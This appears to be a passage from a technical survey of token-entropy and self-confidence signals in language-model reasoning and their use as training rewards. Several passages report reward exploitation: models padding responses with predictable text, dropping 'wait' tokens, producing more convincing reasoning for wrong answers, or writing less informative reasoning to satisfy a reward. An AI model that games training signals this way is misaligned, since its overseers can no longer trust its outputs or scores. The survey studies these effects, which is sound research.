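How often models settle on an answer before they start reasoning depends on the task. When Garcia probed models while they were writing, fewer than 5% of the answers had been fixed early. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment with simple classifiers trained to read the intermediate and final results of arithmetic problems from a model's internal activations. Before the reasoning began, the classifiers could read the final answer in only 32% of cases. Models can commit early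 more easily on multiple-choice questions, because the options are already in the prompt and a guess among five is right 20% of the time. At least three of the four benchmarks in the flaw study are multiple-choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested shortcut detection only on challenging mathematics questions, so their results do not show how many false alarms it would raise on questions that a model can answer immediately.

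Model size raises the same difficulty. Gai and colleagues tested three Qwen models on chemistry questions before any reinforcement learning. Premature confidence became more common as model size rose from 1.7 to 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they concluded that larger models are inherently more prone to it. But larger models also contain more chemistry knowledge, so more of the questions are easy for them. The trend persisted among correct answers, as one would expect if the larger models could already answer more of the questions before they began reasoning.

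## Averages over the whole trace, fluent errors and hesitant correct reasoning

Most tokens in a trace are nearly certain whether the reasoning is right or wrong, so a whole-trace average depends mainly on the few points where the text could continue in several ways. At some of these points only the wording varies, while at others the text expresses doubt about a step or changes approach. The average doesn't distinguish between the two, so a fluent solution with a mistake can score higher than a correct but hesitant one.

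### What a trace average is made of

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model generated while solving AIME problems. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672 nats, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693 nats).

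The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions, while those with the highest entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "since", "thus" and "suppose". Wang, Yu and colleagues call these high-entropy words forking tokens, because they often determine which way the reasoning goes. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HTPO*, found the same division when they repeated the analysis on 500 other mathematics problems.

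Given these figures, the more certain half of the tokens accounts for at most about 4% of the average entropy, and the top 20% accounts for at least 40%. The top group's share is probably much higher, since many of the tokens in between probably have entropy far below 0.672. Average log-probability behaves similarly when a model scores text that it sampled at temperature 1.0.

Entropy alone can't distinguish uncertainty about the reasoning from a choice between interchangeable words. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy spikes often occur at connectives such as "for", "since" and "given". If a model is equally likely to write "since", "because" or "as", the entropy is 1.1 nats, well inside the top 20% of tokens, yet the argument continues the same way after all three. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the 5% of tokens with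 the highest entropy in each trace often include "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", which are more likely to signal real doubt.

### Early tokens steer the reasoning, late tokens reflect it

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, found that entropy is high at the start of a response, lower in the middle and high again near the end. They studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training with correct answers. To measure how much an uncertain token matters, they used a replacement test:

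1. Take a high-entropy token from a response and replace it with the most likely alternative.
2. Have the model finish the response 32 times from the original token and 32 times from the replacement.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two sets.

Replacing tokens in the first fifth of the response changed accuracy considerably, but replacing tokens in the last fifth hardly changed it. The late tokens still had higher entropy in wrong responses than in right ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model may implicitly detect its errors by then. The entropy could also be higher because wrong responses come disproportionately from hard problems.

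The tokens that most influence the answer are therefore not necessarily the best evidence of whether it is correct. High entropy at the start may only mean that several approaches are available, and the model can still choose a good one. Near the end, the model has usually chosen an approach and worked through it, so remaining uncertainty is more likely to mean that something has gone wrong. This would explain why the confidence of the last tokens was more useful for filtering votes than that of the first tokens, which a whole-trace average also includes.

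Deng and colleagues also found that replacing tokens changed accuracy less in low-perplexity responses, which they take as a sign of more robust reasoning. However, a response that was almost certain to end in a wrong answer would also show little change, because its accuracy would be close to zero before and after the replacement.

### A fluent error and a hesitant correction

Consider this problem: a van drives 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. How long would it take to drive 180 km at its average speed for the round trip? One solution is short and wrong:

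> The average speed is (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 km/h. At that speed, 180 km takes 180 / 45 = 4 hours.

Another is longer and right:

> For the average speed, maybe take the middle of 30 and 60. But wait, the van spends longer at 30 km/h, so use the times instead: 60 / 30 = 2 hours out and 60 / 60 = 1 hour back. That is 120 km in 3 hours, or 40 km/h. Then 180 / 40 = 4.5 hours.

The only faulty step in the wrong solution is averaging the two speeds. The division that follows is correct, given that step. The table's token probabilities for both solutions are invented for illustration, and the token counts are approximate.

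| Kind of token | Illustrative probability | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine text and arithmetic | 0.98 | 34 | 72 |
| Ordinary choices of wording | 0.70 | 5 | 12 |
| Start of the faulty step | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Hesitation and change of approach | 0.20 | 0 | 6 |
| Total tokens | | 40 | 90 |

The average log-probabilities are

$$\text{wrong: }\frac{34\ln 0.98+5\ln 0.70+\ln 0.60}{40}\approx-0.075$$

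$$\text{right: }\frac{72\ln 0.98+12\ln 0.70+6\ln 0.20}{90}\approx-0.171$$

The wrong solution scores higher, so in GRPO it would receive the larger advantage, and training would make both the faulty step and the lack of hesitation more likely. Six tokens cause the whole difference. Without them, the right solution would average −0.068 and score slightly higher than the wrong one.

Some uncertainty at the faulty step would not change the result. If the model gave the first token of that step a probability of only 0.05, the wrong solution would still average −0.137. Answer confidence would not help either, because each answer follows directly from the arithmetic before it, so the model would give it a probability near 1.

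Real traces are much longer, but the same effect may have contributed to the poor results of perplexity in Du and colleagues' tests.

### What uncertainty in a trace can reveal

Despite this weakness, trace scores don't require a short answer that a program can locate, and they provide a value at every token while the model is still writing. Most whole-trace rewards average these values into one number, which hides the differences between tokens.

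Uncertainty in the trace also gives some information about errors. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces into segments at each blank line. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro label each segment as valid or invalid, with human checks. More than 85% of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. Average entropy rose sharply at these transitions, and invalid segments had higher entropy overall than valid ones.

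The model then usually continued with steps that each followed plausibly from the last but still led to the wrong answer. In 43.5% of the traces with errors, only one segment was labelled invalid. A segment counted as invalid only if it introduced an error that prevented a correct answer, so later steps that followed from the mistake could count as valid. The low entropy of "valid" segments may therefore come partly from fluent reasoning built on an earlier mistake.

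*Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) describes a similar mixture in reasoning about images. Traces with hallucinated content had more frequent and larger entropy spikes, but also longer stretches of low entropy. The spikes raise a trace's average entropy and the low stretches reduce it, so the average can hide both.

A spike is also much better at showing where errors tend to occur than at identifying a particular error. Across five models and four sets of mathematics problems, *InfoDensity* (2026) found that the change in entropy at a single step was too noisy to show whether the step was correct. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because their spike became visible when they aligned many traces at known errors and averaged them. In an ordinary 1,000-token trace, about 200 tokens would exceed the 0.672 threshold, and most of them would be unrelated to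 any error.

Patterns over the whole trace are more consistent. In *InfoDensity*, the entropy of correct traces fell faster and ended lower than that of incorrect ones. *ERR+* (2026) reports a sustained fall in entropy in correct traces after initial exploration, and *EAGer* (2025) found that traces with higher entropy peaks were less likely to be correct. So in traces that models write without a confidence reward, hesitant reasoning is on average more likely to be wrong. The van example is an exception. But hard problems lead to both more hesitation and more errors, so the tendency could be weaker or absent among attempts at a single problem.

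Confidence at later steps can also be too high. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the calibration error of token log-probability rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. This would be expected if text that follows from a mistake is as predictable as text that follows from a correct step. However, only longer solutions have an eighth step, so the later figure may also reflect harder problems. Confidence at later steps can still help rank attempts.

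Deng and colleagues rewarded correct answers and used the perplexity of the whole trace to slightly adjust the strength of each update. They strengthened updates from traces with lower perplexity than others for the same problem, and weakened the rest. The correctness of its final answer still determined whether training reinforced or discouraged a trace. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 46.0%. The adjustment changed the advantage by only 1% for a trace one standard deviation from the average, so it would be worth repeating the training runs before attributing the whole gain to it.

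### Hesitation as exploration

The main argument against penalising hesitation is that hesitating lets a model find solutions it would otherwise miss. When Zhu and colleagues had the model continue again from the last valid segment before an error, at least one new continuation reached the right answer in more than 20% of the failed traces. A model that stops to reconsider can sometimes make that correction within the same trace.

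Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the value of uncertainty at forking tokens more directly by changing the sampling temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved accuracy, whereas raising it at the other tokens could produce nonsense.

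They then trained models with correct answers but updated them using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

| Model | Update on all tokens | Update on top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse, so most of what the models learned from correct answers came from the minority of tokens where they were uncertain.

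The reward was the correctness of the answer, and entropy only determined which tokens the update used, so this result does not mean that confidence on forking tokens is a good reward. It does suggest that a whole-trace confidence reward puts those tokens at risk. They contribute most of the average entropy, so one of the easiest ways to raise the score is to make them more predictable or use fewer of them. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) observed this in training, where the two variants trained with Intuitor, out of five compared, ended with the highest self-certainty and the fewest transition words such as "however" and "wait".

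More hesitation isn't always better. *Less Data Approximates More* itself discards training traces with more than ten transition words, on the grounds that they repeatedly reverse their own conclusions. Zhu and colleagues treat hesitation differently depending on when it occurs. If entropy spikes at the start of a step, their method inserts "Wait," and checks whether a better continuation follows. Near the end of the token budget, it replaces "Wait" with a marker that ends the reasoning.

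Lower entropy can also be an improvement. Early in Deng and colleagues' training with correct answers, entropy fell fastest in wrong responses and most on tokens unrelated to the task. Garbled text and mixed languages became less common. A confidence reward could have the same benefit, but it would also penalise a useful "wait", because the score doesn't depend on what the token does.

### Scoring only the least certain tokens

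One way to score fewer tokens is to rank them by confidence and use only part of the ranking. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted the self-certainty values in each response and trained separate models, each rewarded for the average within one band of the ranking. The reward did not use correct answers.

Rewarding certainty on the most certain 10% of tokens brought quick gains, then a substantial decline. Rewarding it on the least certain 10% preserved more of the early improvement, and validation accuracy ended at about 60%. This is surprising if hesitation is valuable, because the second reward should penalise hesitation most directly. Perhaps the first reward is easier to exploit. A model can increase it by adding a little highly predictable text, but to increase the second it has to remove the weakest points throughout the response.

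Lu and colleagues' full method compares responses at several levels of certainty:

1. Sort the self-certainty values in each response from highest to lowest.
2. Average them within several windows along the sorted list.
3. Count how many windows are more certain in one response than in another. If there are enough, the first response wins the comparison.
4. Give a reward of 1 to each response that beats at least three quarters of the others for the same problem, and 0 to the rest.

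The comparison excludes responses that are too short for the windows. Across three small models, average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points higher than with Intuitor. The windows prevent a few extremely certain tokens from deciding the result, but a wrong solution that is more predictable at every level would still win every comparison.

### Confidence on newly computed numbers

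Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, score only the numbers that the model computes, which excludes uncertainty about wording. A numerical token counts as computed if it does not appear in the question. In the van problem, "45" and "40" would count, but "30", "60" and "180" would not.

They take the entropy at each computed number and keep only the highest value, $H_{\max}$, which represents the least certain calculation. The confidence score is

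$$C=e^{-H_{\max}}.$$

It is 1 if the model is completely certain of every computed number, and it approaches 0 as the model becomes less certain of the number it is least sure about.

The method uses correct answers in two ways. The model receives an ordinary reward for a correct final answer, and the correctness of that answer also determines the sign of the confidence term:

$$r_{\text{confidence}}=\begin{cases}+0.1\,C & \text{if the final answer is correct}\\-0.3\,C & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

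When every attempt at a problem is wrong, this reward therefore favours the least confident attempt, while a label-free confidence reward would favour the most confident one.

Wang and Zhang compared the highest entropy with the lowest and with the average over all computed numbers. Before this training, each model had learned from outlines, written by a larger model, that described how to solve a problem without using the problem's numbers. The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics word problems.

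| Confidence term | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.95% | 82.31% | 83.85% | 83.63% |
| Most certain number | 75.47% | 81.98% | 83.67% | 83.97% |
| Average over numbers | 75.43% | 81.95% | 83.35% | 83.88% |
| Least certain number | 77.33% | 84.50% | 84.72% | 84.50% |

Scoring by the least certain number was the only method that helped all four models. Averaging confidence over all the numbers made three of them slightly worse than using no confidence term, even though this average already excluded the wording. A solution may contain many easy calculations and one doubtful one, and the easy ones can mask the doubtful one in the average. This is a milder version of the problem with averaging over the whole trace.

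The gains are small, ranging from 0.6 to 1.5 points on GSM8K, the benchmark used for training. About 1.6 points of Qwen2.5's 2.2-point average gain come from a single benchmark of problems with tables. The gains also depend on the reward and penalty weights. Of four combinations tested on GSM8K, three left Qwen2.5 below the 88.3% it reached without a confidence term.

The score also became better at separating right solutions from wrong ones. Wang and Zhang compared their full method with ordinary training on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning, and counted how often $C$ exceeded 0.5.

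| Model and training | Wrong solutions above 0.5 | Right solutions above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama, full method | 15.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5, full method | 10.4% | 16.7% |

After ordinary training, Llama's wrong solutions were more likely than its right ones to exceed the threshold, and for Qwen2.5 the two rates were almost equal. This is a reason for caution about using the score without correct answers to check against. The score clearly separated right solutions from wrong ones only after training in which correct answers set the sign. These figures use one threshold and pool all the problems, so the score might still separate right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The ablation has no label-free version that could settle this.

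Even a reliable score on computed numbers would miss errors of interpretation. In one of Wang and Zhang's examples, a company pays a full pension of \$50,000 a year after 40 years of work. After 20 years, an employee earns 5% of that amount for each further year, so someone who leaves after 30 years should receive \$25,000 a year. The model with ordinary training misread the rule and arrived at \$550,000, although every multiplication and addition in its solution was correct. The method would also not have scored one of the model's intermediate results, \$50,000, because that number appears in the question.

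## Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

A confidence score that is good at picking out right answers can still favour bad reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer by a faulty argument. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the temperature of water whose molecules form a rigid lattice, with the options 0°C, 32°C, 100°C and 212°C. One solution reaches 0°C on the grounds that the water is frozen and the other three options are boiling points. The answer is right, and because most other attempts agree with it, a majority vote gives this solution full credit. But water does not boil at 32°C, and a model trained on the solution may later answer that it does.

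Someone who only needs an answer may not care how the model reached it. The reasoning matters more in training, because rewarding a trace also makes the model more likely to repeat any false claim in it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) raises the same objection to rewards based only on the final answer. Every path to the right answer earns the same reward, so a model can earn it by guessing first and then writing a plausible justification.

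The problem is worst in multiple choice, where a model can be right by luck. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Jang and colleagues tested got 32.4% of GPQA's four-option questions right before any training. If it had either reasoned soundly or guessed blindly on each question, it would have reasoned soundly on about 10% of them, and about 70% of its right answers would have been lucky guesses. Real models rarely guess blindly, so the true share of lucky guesses is probably lower.

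Jang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini judge the model's reasoning. On GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, the answer and the reasoning were each right 84.2% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the answer was right 84.5% of the time and the reasoning 79.2%.

### Lucky derivations in mathematics

A model can reach the right answer by luck even when it has to produce a number. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested a fine-tuned Llama model on 879 GSM8K problems and found 60 solutions with a right answer and at least one faulty step. In one of them, the model assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old. The answer was still right because it depended only on the sum of their ages.

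Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, identified six types of such faults in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a reward for correct answers. The most common was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In the faults they call miracle steps, the correct result suddenly appears without a valid derivation.

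Mang and colleagues suspect that the model has sometimes memorized the answer. When they made it answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

Counting right answers reached by faulty reasoning can make a model look much more capable than it is. In 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the Qwen model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least one of its solutions as sound on only 26.7%.

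Stronger models also reached right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems that the Qwen model had solved only through faulty reasoning. Of GPT-5's 29 right answers on these problems, 4 rested on faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates would presumably be lower on ordinary problems.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check the models' derivations. A larger share of right answers had faulty reasoning on harder benchmarks. Sampling more solutions and selecting among them with a reward model did not eliminate the problem.

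### How CORE-PO scores the reasoning

Jang and colleagues' training method, CORE-PO, rewards a model for reasoning that it judges to be correct. It uses P(True), the model's own verdict on a text, and needs no correct answers:

1. Sample five traces for a question.
2. Ask the model whether the reasoning in each trace is correct. The probability it gives to "true" is $C(r\mid x)$.
3. Ask separately whether the answer is correct, given the question and the reasoning. This gives $C(a\mid r,x)$.
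4. Multiply the two scores.
5. Train the model to prefer traces with higher scores.

Suppose one trace scores 0.95 for its answer and 0.40 for its reasoning, and another scores 0.90 and 0.80. The first trace has the higher answer score, but CORE-PO multiplies the two scores, which gives 0.38 for the first trace and 0.72 for the second, so it trains the model to prefer the second.

The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO). In its usual form, the loss for a preferred trace $s^w$ and a rejected trace $s^l$ is

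$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(s^w\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(s^l\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(s^l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the model's probability for $s^w$ relative to $s^l$ rises above the original model's.

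Instead of judging the reasoning as a whole, the model can judge each statement in turn after seeing the earlier ones. The score is then the average over all $K$ statements:

$$C(r\mid x)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}C(r_k\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})$$

An average can hide a single false statement. Nine statements at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86, which beats ten statements at 0.85.

For the Llama model, judging each statement gave higher accuracy than judging the whole reasoning on GSM8K (88.5% versus 86.8%) but lower accuracy on GPQA (34.1% versus 35.5%). Jang and colleagues used the whole-reasoning version for their main results.

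### Confident answers with faulty reasoning on GPQA

Before training anything, Jang and colleagues tested whether they could use the reasoning score to pick solutions with better reasoning. The Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each GPQA question. The researchers selected one solution by its answer's share of the vote and another by its CORE-PO score, and o4-mini judged the reasoning in both.

Among the solutions with the highest vote shares, the answer was right more often than the reasoning. This gap was much smaller among those with the highest CORE-PO scores, which suggests that the model can detect some of its own bad reasoning when prompted. But the smallest group in the comparison, the most confident 5% of solutions, covers only about 20 questions.

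Voting was also bound to do poorly at this task, because all traces that end on the same answer have the same vote share.

### Training on verdicts and training on votes

Jang and colleagues then compared CORE-PO with SC-PO, which trains a model to prefer traces whose answers win more votes. The table gives accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the model makes a single attempt and always writes the most likely token. They trained on questions from GSM8K, ARC, GPQA and MATH, but not on Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, or CRUXEval, in which it predicts the output of a Python function. They tested the last two only with the Llama model.

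| Benchmark | Llama, untrained | Llama, SC-PO | Llama, CORE-PO | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, SC-PO | Qwen, CORE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.8 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.5 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 34.3 | 37.5 |
| MATH, level 5 | 22.6 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| CRUXEval | 34.8 | 43.8 | 47.1 | – | – | – |
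| Game of 24 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 18.8 | – | – | – |

With the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, CORE-PO leads on both multiple-choice benchmarks but has no advantage on the hardest MATH problems. Jang and colleagues say this is because faulty reasoning reaches confident answers more easily in multiple choice. The explanation is plausible, but the gaps are small. On GPQA, CORE-PO leads by about 9 of 509 questions with Llama and about 16 with Qwen, and each result comes from a single training run.

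The largest gain is on Game of 24, which is not multiple choice. Even without training, using P(True) to choose among eight attempts gave the Llama model 21.0% accuracy, compared with 15.3% for voting. Checking that an equation gives 24 is probably easier than finding one. Correct equations can also take several forms, which splits the vote. After CORE-PO training, the model seems to achieve much of this gain with a single attempt.

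### What else differed between the two methods

The comparison between SC-PO and CORE-PO cannot show how much of the gain comes from scoring the reasoning, because the two methods also estimate confidence differently. SC-PO counts votes, while CORE-PO asks the model to judge correctness. CORE-PO also multiplies its score for the reasoning by a score for the answer, so part of its advantage could come from judging answers better. A fairer test would train one model on P(True) for the answer alone and another on P(True) for the reasoning, with everything else the same.

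CORE-PO's score for the whole reasoning even includes something like a vote, because the prompt gives the model four other attempts at the question and the score can reflect whether they reach the same result.

The two methods also learn from different pairs of traces. SC-PO pairs two traces only if the vote counts for their answers differ by at least three out of eight, so it never compares traces with the same answer. CORE-PO can compare such traces, so it can teach the model to prefer sound reasoning over faulty reasoning that reaches the same answer. CORE-PO also keeps sampling new traces from the model during training, whereas SC-PO used two rounds of pairs prepared in advance.

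In the GPQA experiment, Jang and colleagues counted reasoning as wrong whenever the answer was wrong, so more right answers can raise reasoning accuracy even if the arguments are no better. They also relied on o4-mini's judgement without checking it against human ratings. On ARC, the Llama model's average confidence score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 after CORE-PO, but its reasoning accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%.

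CORE-PO is therefore evidence for training on a model's evaluations of its own traces, but it doesn't show that averaging token probabilities over the trace would have the same effect.

### Adding reasoning confidence to correct answers

Jang and colleagues also trained the Llama model on ARC to prefer traces with correct answers, then repeated the training with reasoning confidence as part of the preference.

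| Training signal | Answer accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| Correct answer and reasoning confidence | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Reasoning confidence improved the reasoning far more than it improved the answers. Training on correct answers without it seems to have made the reasoning worse than the untrained model's, which was right 79.2% of the time.

The model trained only on correct answers tended to discuss every option at length and make mistakes about options it did not choose. In one example, it correctly chose 0°C as the freezing point of water but added that water boils at 32°F. When the reward included reasoning confidence, the model explained only the option it chose.

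Some of the improvement may therefore come from making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an argument with four claims is entirely right 81% of the time. Reasoning with fewer claims is more likely to be entirely right, but the model hasn't necessarily learned more science.

### Fluent text and reasoning judged sound

A model can assign high probability to the tokens of a claim and still label the claim false when asked to check it, so a high average token probability does not mean that the model would rate the reasoning as sound.

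*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well token probabilities identify faulty steps. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters solved mathematics problems, and a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps labeled their steps. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.72 on GSM8K, but only 0.53 to 0.57 on MinervaMATH, the hardest of the three benchmarks. Perplexity performed about equally well. Both measures help somewhat to identify faulty steps in easy problems, but are close to chance on hard ones.

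Mavi and colleagues compared scores for whole solutions with scores for individual steps. In step-by-step scoring, one doubtful step is enough to flag the whole solution. The last two columns give the share of solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning that each method flagged.

| Source of the score | AUROC, whole | AUROC, by step | Caught, whole | Caught, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 5% | 0% |
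| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 13% | 22% |
| Llama judge of the same size | 0.586 | 0.676 | 13% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 50% | 30% |

The Llama judge, the closest to CORE-PO's self-assessment, did better when it scored each step. GPT-4.1-mini did better when it scored the whole solution, so scoring each step does not help every judge. Self-certainty measured by step fell below chance on GSM8K, probably because the model used a calculator whose results changed the text between steps. On a conversational task without a calculator, scoring each step raised self-certainty's AUROC from 0.523 to 0.849.

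The share of cases each score catches is weaker evidence than its AUROC, because that share depends on the score's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

Step scores may also help a model correct itself. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) reports that models fixed more wrong answers when given a confidence score for each step than when told only that the answer was wrong.

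The main weakness of a verdict is that it depends on the judge recognising the fault. When Wang, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two open models of 70 to 72 billion parameters whether solutions were sound, all three often disagreed with the human checkers. Mang and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a list of typical faults to look for, and it reached an F1 of only about 0.55, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.90. Stronger models can evidently judge reasoning much better, but in self-training the judge is no stronger than the model that wrote the solution. Premature confidence is another possible sign of faulty reasoning that doesn't depend on a verdict, but it was weak on some benchmarks.

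### CoRA

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, penalise a model for being more confident in an answer than its reasoning justifies. They work only with multiple-choice questions and calculate three quantities for each trace:

- $A$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
- $C$ is the answer confidence. It is the probability of the chosen option's letter after the reasoning, divided by the total probability of all the option letters.
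- $Q$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reasoning supports the chosen answer.

Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, produces the support score using the question, the options, the reasoning and the chosen answer, but not the correct answer. It rates eight aspects, including whether the reasoning uses relevant evidence, makes coherent inferences and leads to the chosen option. CoRA's reward is not intrinsic because it depends on both correct answers and an outside judge.

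With Xiong and colleagues' settings, the reward $R$ is

$$R=A(1+0.2\,T)-0.2\,(1-A)\,C-0.1\max(C-Q,0),$$

where $T$ measures how well confidence and support agree:

$$T=\mathrm{clip}\big(0.6\,Q+0.4\,C-0.6\max(C-Q,0)-0.4\max(Q-C,0),\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps $T$ between 0 and 1. Right answers earn between 0.9 and 1.2, and wrong answers between −0.3 and 0, so even a badly supported right answer earns more than any wrong one. The reward for a right answer with a given support score is highest when confidence equals that score, while for a wrong answer the reward rises as confidence falls.

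The next table compares CoRA with ordinary GRPO on correct answers. Each model trained on 200 questions and answered 500 others. The mismatch is the average absolute difference between $C$ and $Q$, in percentage points, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CoRA | Mismatch, GRPO | Mismatch, CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA, Ministral 8B | 79.8% | 80.2% | 4.6 | 1.7 |
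| MathQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 76.4% | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| MathQA, Gemma 2 9B | 61.8% | 63.4% | 15.7 | 11.3 |
| MedQA, Ministral 8B | 66.8% | 64.6% | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| MedQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 52.0% | 22.3 | 20.3 |
| MedQA, Gemma 2 9B | 54.6% | 55.6% | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| OpenBookQA, Ministral 8B | 86.4% | 87.4% | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% | 86.0% | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 7.6 | 7.3 |

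CoRA reduced the mismatch in all nine cases and had little consistent effect on accuracy. But with either of two other judges, ordinary GRPO had a smaller mismatch than CoRA for Ministral and Qwen on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. One of those judges, GPT-OSS 20B, had supplied the support scores during training.

The mismatch fell mainly because the support scores rose. Confidence stayed close to 100% throughout, as expected if the reasoning has already determined the answer. The figures for Gemma on MedQA imply an average confidence of about 98% after CoRA, although its accuracy was only 55.6%. The Llama judge gave the reasoning an average support score of 94%, up from 83% with ordinary GRPO, while accuracy rose by one point. Training had apparently made Gemma's reasoning more convincing, including for many wrong answers.

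Rewards that tie reasoning to the answer can fail in other ways. One approach removes part of the reasoning and rewards the model if its answer changes, on the theory that the answer should depend on the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) found that models trained this way learned to write less informative reasoning. This left their answers closer to random guesses, and so more likely to change. With two such rewards, only 27% and 30% of the traces explicitly derived their answer.

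## What happens when each score is used for training

Training on a confidence score makes a model more certain, but the answer it becomes certain of depends on the score. On the earlier question with nine chains of reasoning, rewarding the probability of the whole trace pushes the model towards the minority answer "12", while rewarding the marginal probability pushes it towards the majority answer "15". In experiments, whole-trace rewards have raised accuracy in short runs and on small sets of questions, but longer runs have usually ended in collapse. Rewards based on the answer tokens have been tested less.

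### What each reward favours

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the model before training. He and colleagues start from the standard form of this objective, in which the trained model $p_\theta$ maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\parallel p).$$

$R(y)$ is the reward for trace $y$, $p$ is the frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If each trace's reward is fixed, the optimal solution is

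$$p_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the original probability of each trace by a factor that grows with its reward.

If the reward is the logarithm of a probability and $\beta=1$, the factor is that probability. The table applies this to the nine chains. The model writes chain A with probability 0.2 and then almost always answers "12". It writes each of the other eight chains with probability 0.1 and then usually answers "15".

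| Traces | Probability before training | Factor, joint | Factor, conditional | Factor, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A, "12" | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.99 | 0.238 |
| Chain A, "15" | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.762 |
| Other eight chains, "12" | 0.040 in total | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.238 |
| Other eight chains, "15" | 0.760 in total | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.762 |
| **Share of "12" after training** | 0.238 | **0.353** | **0.215** | **0.089** |

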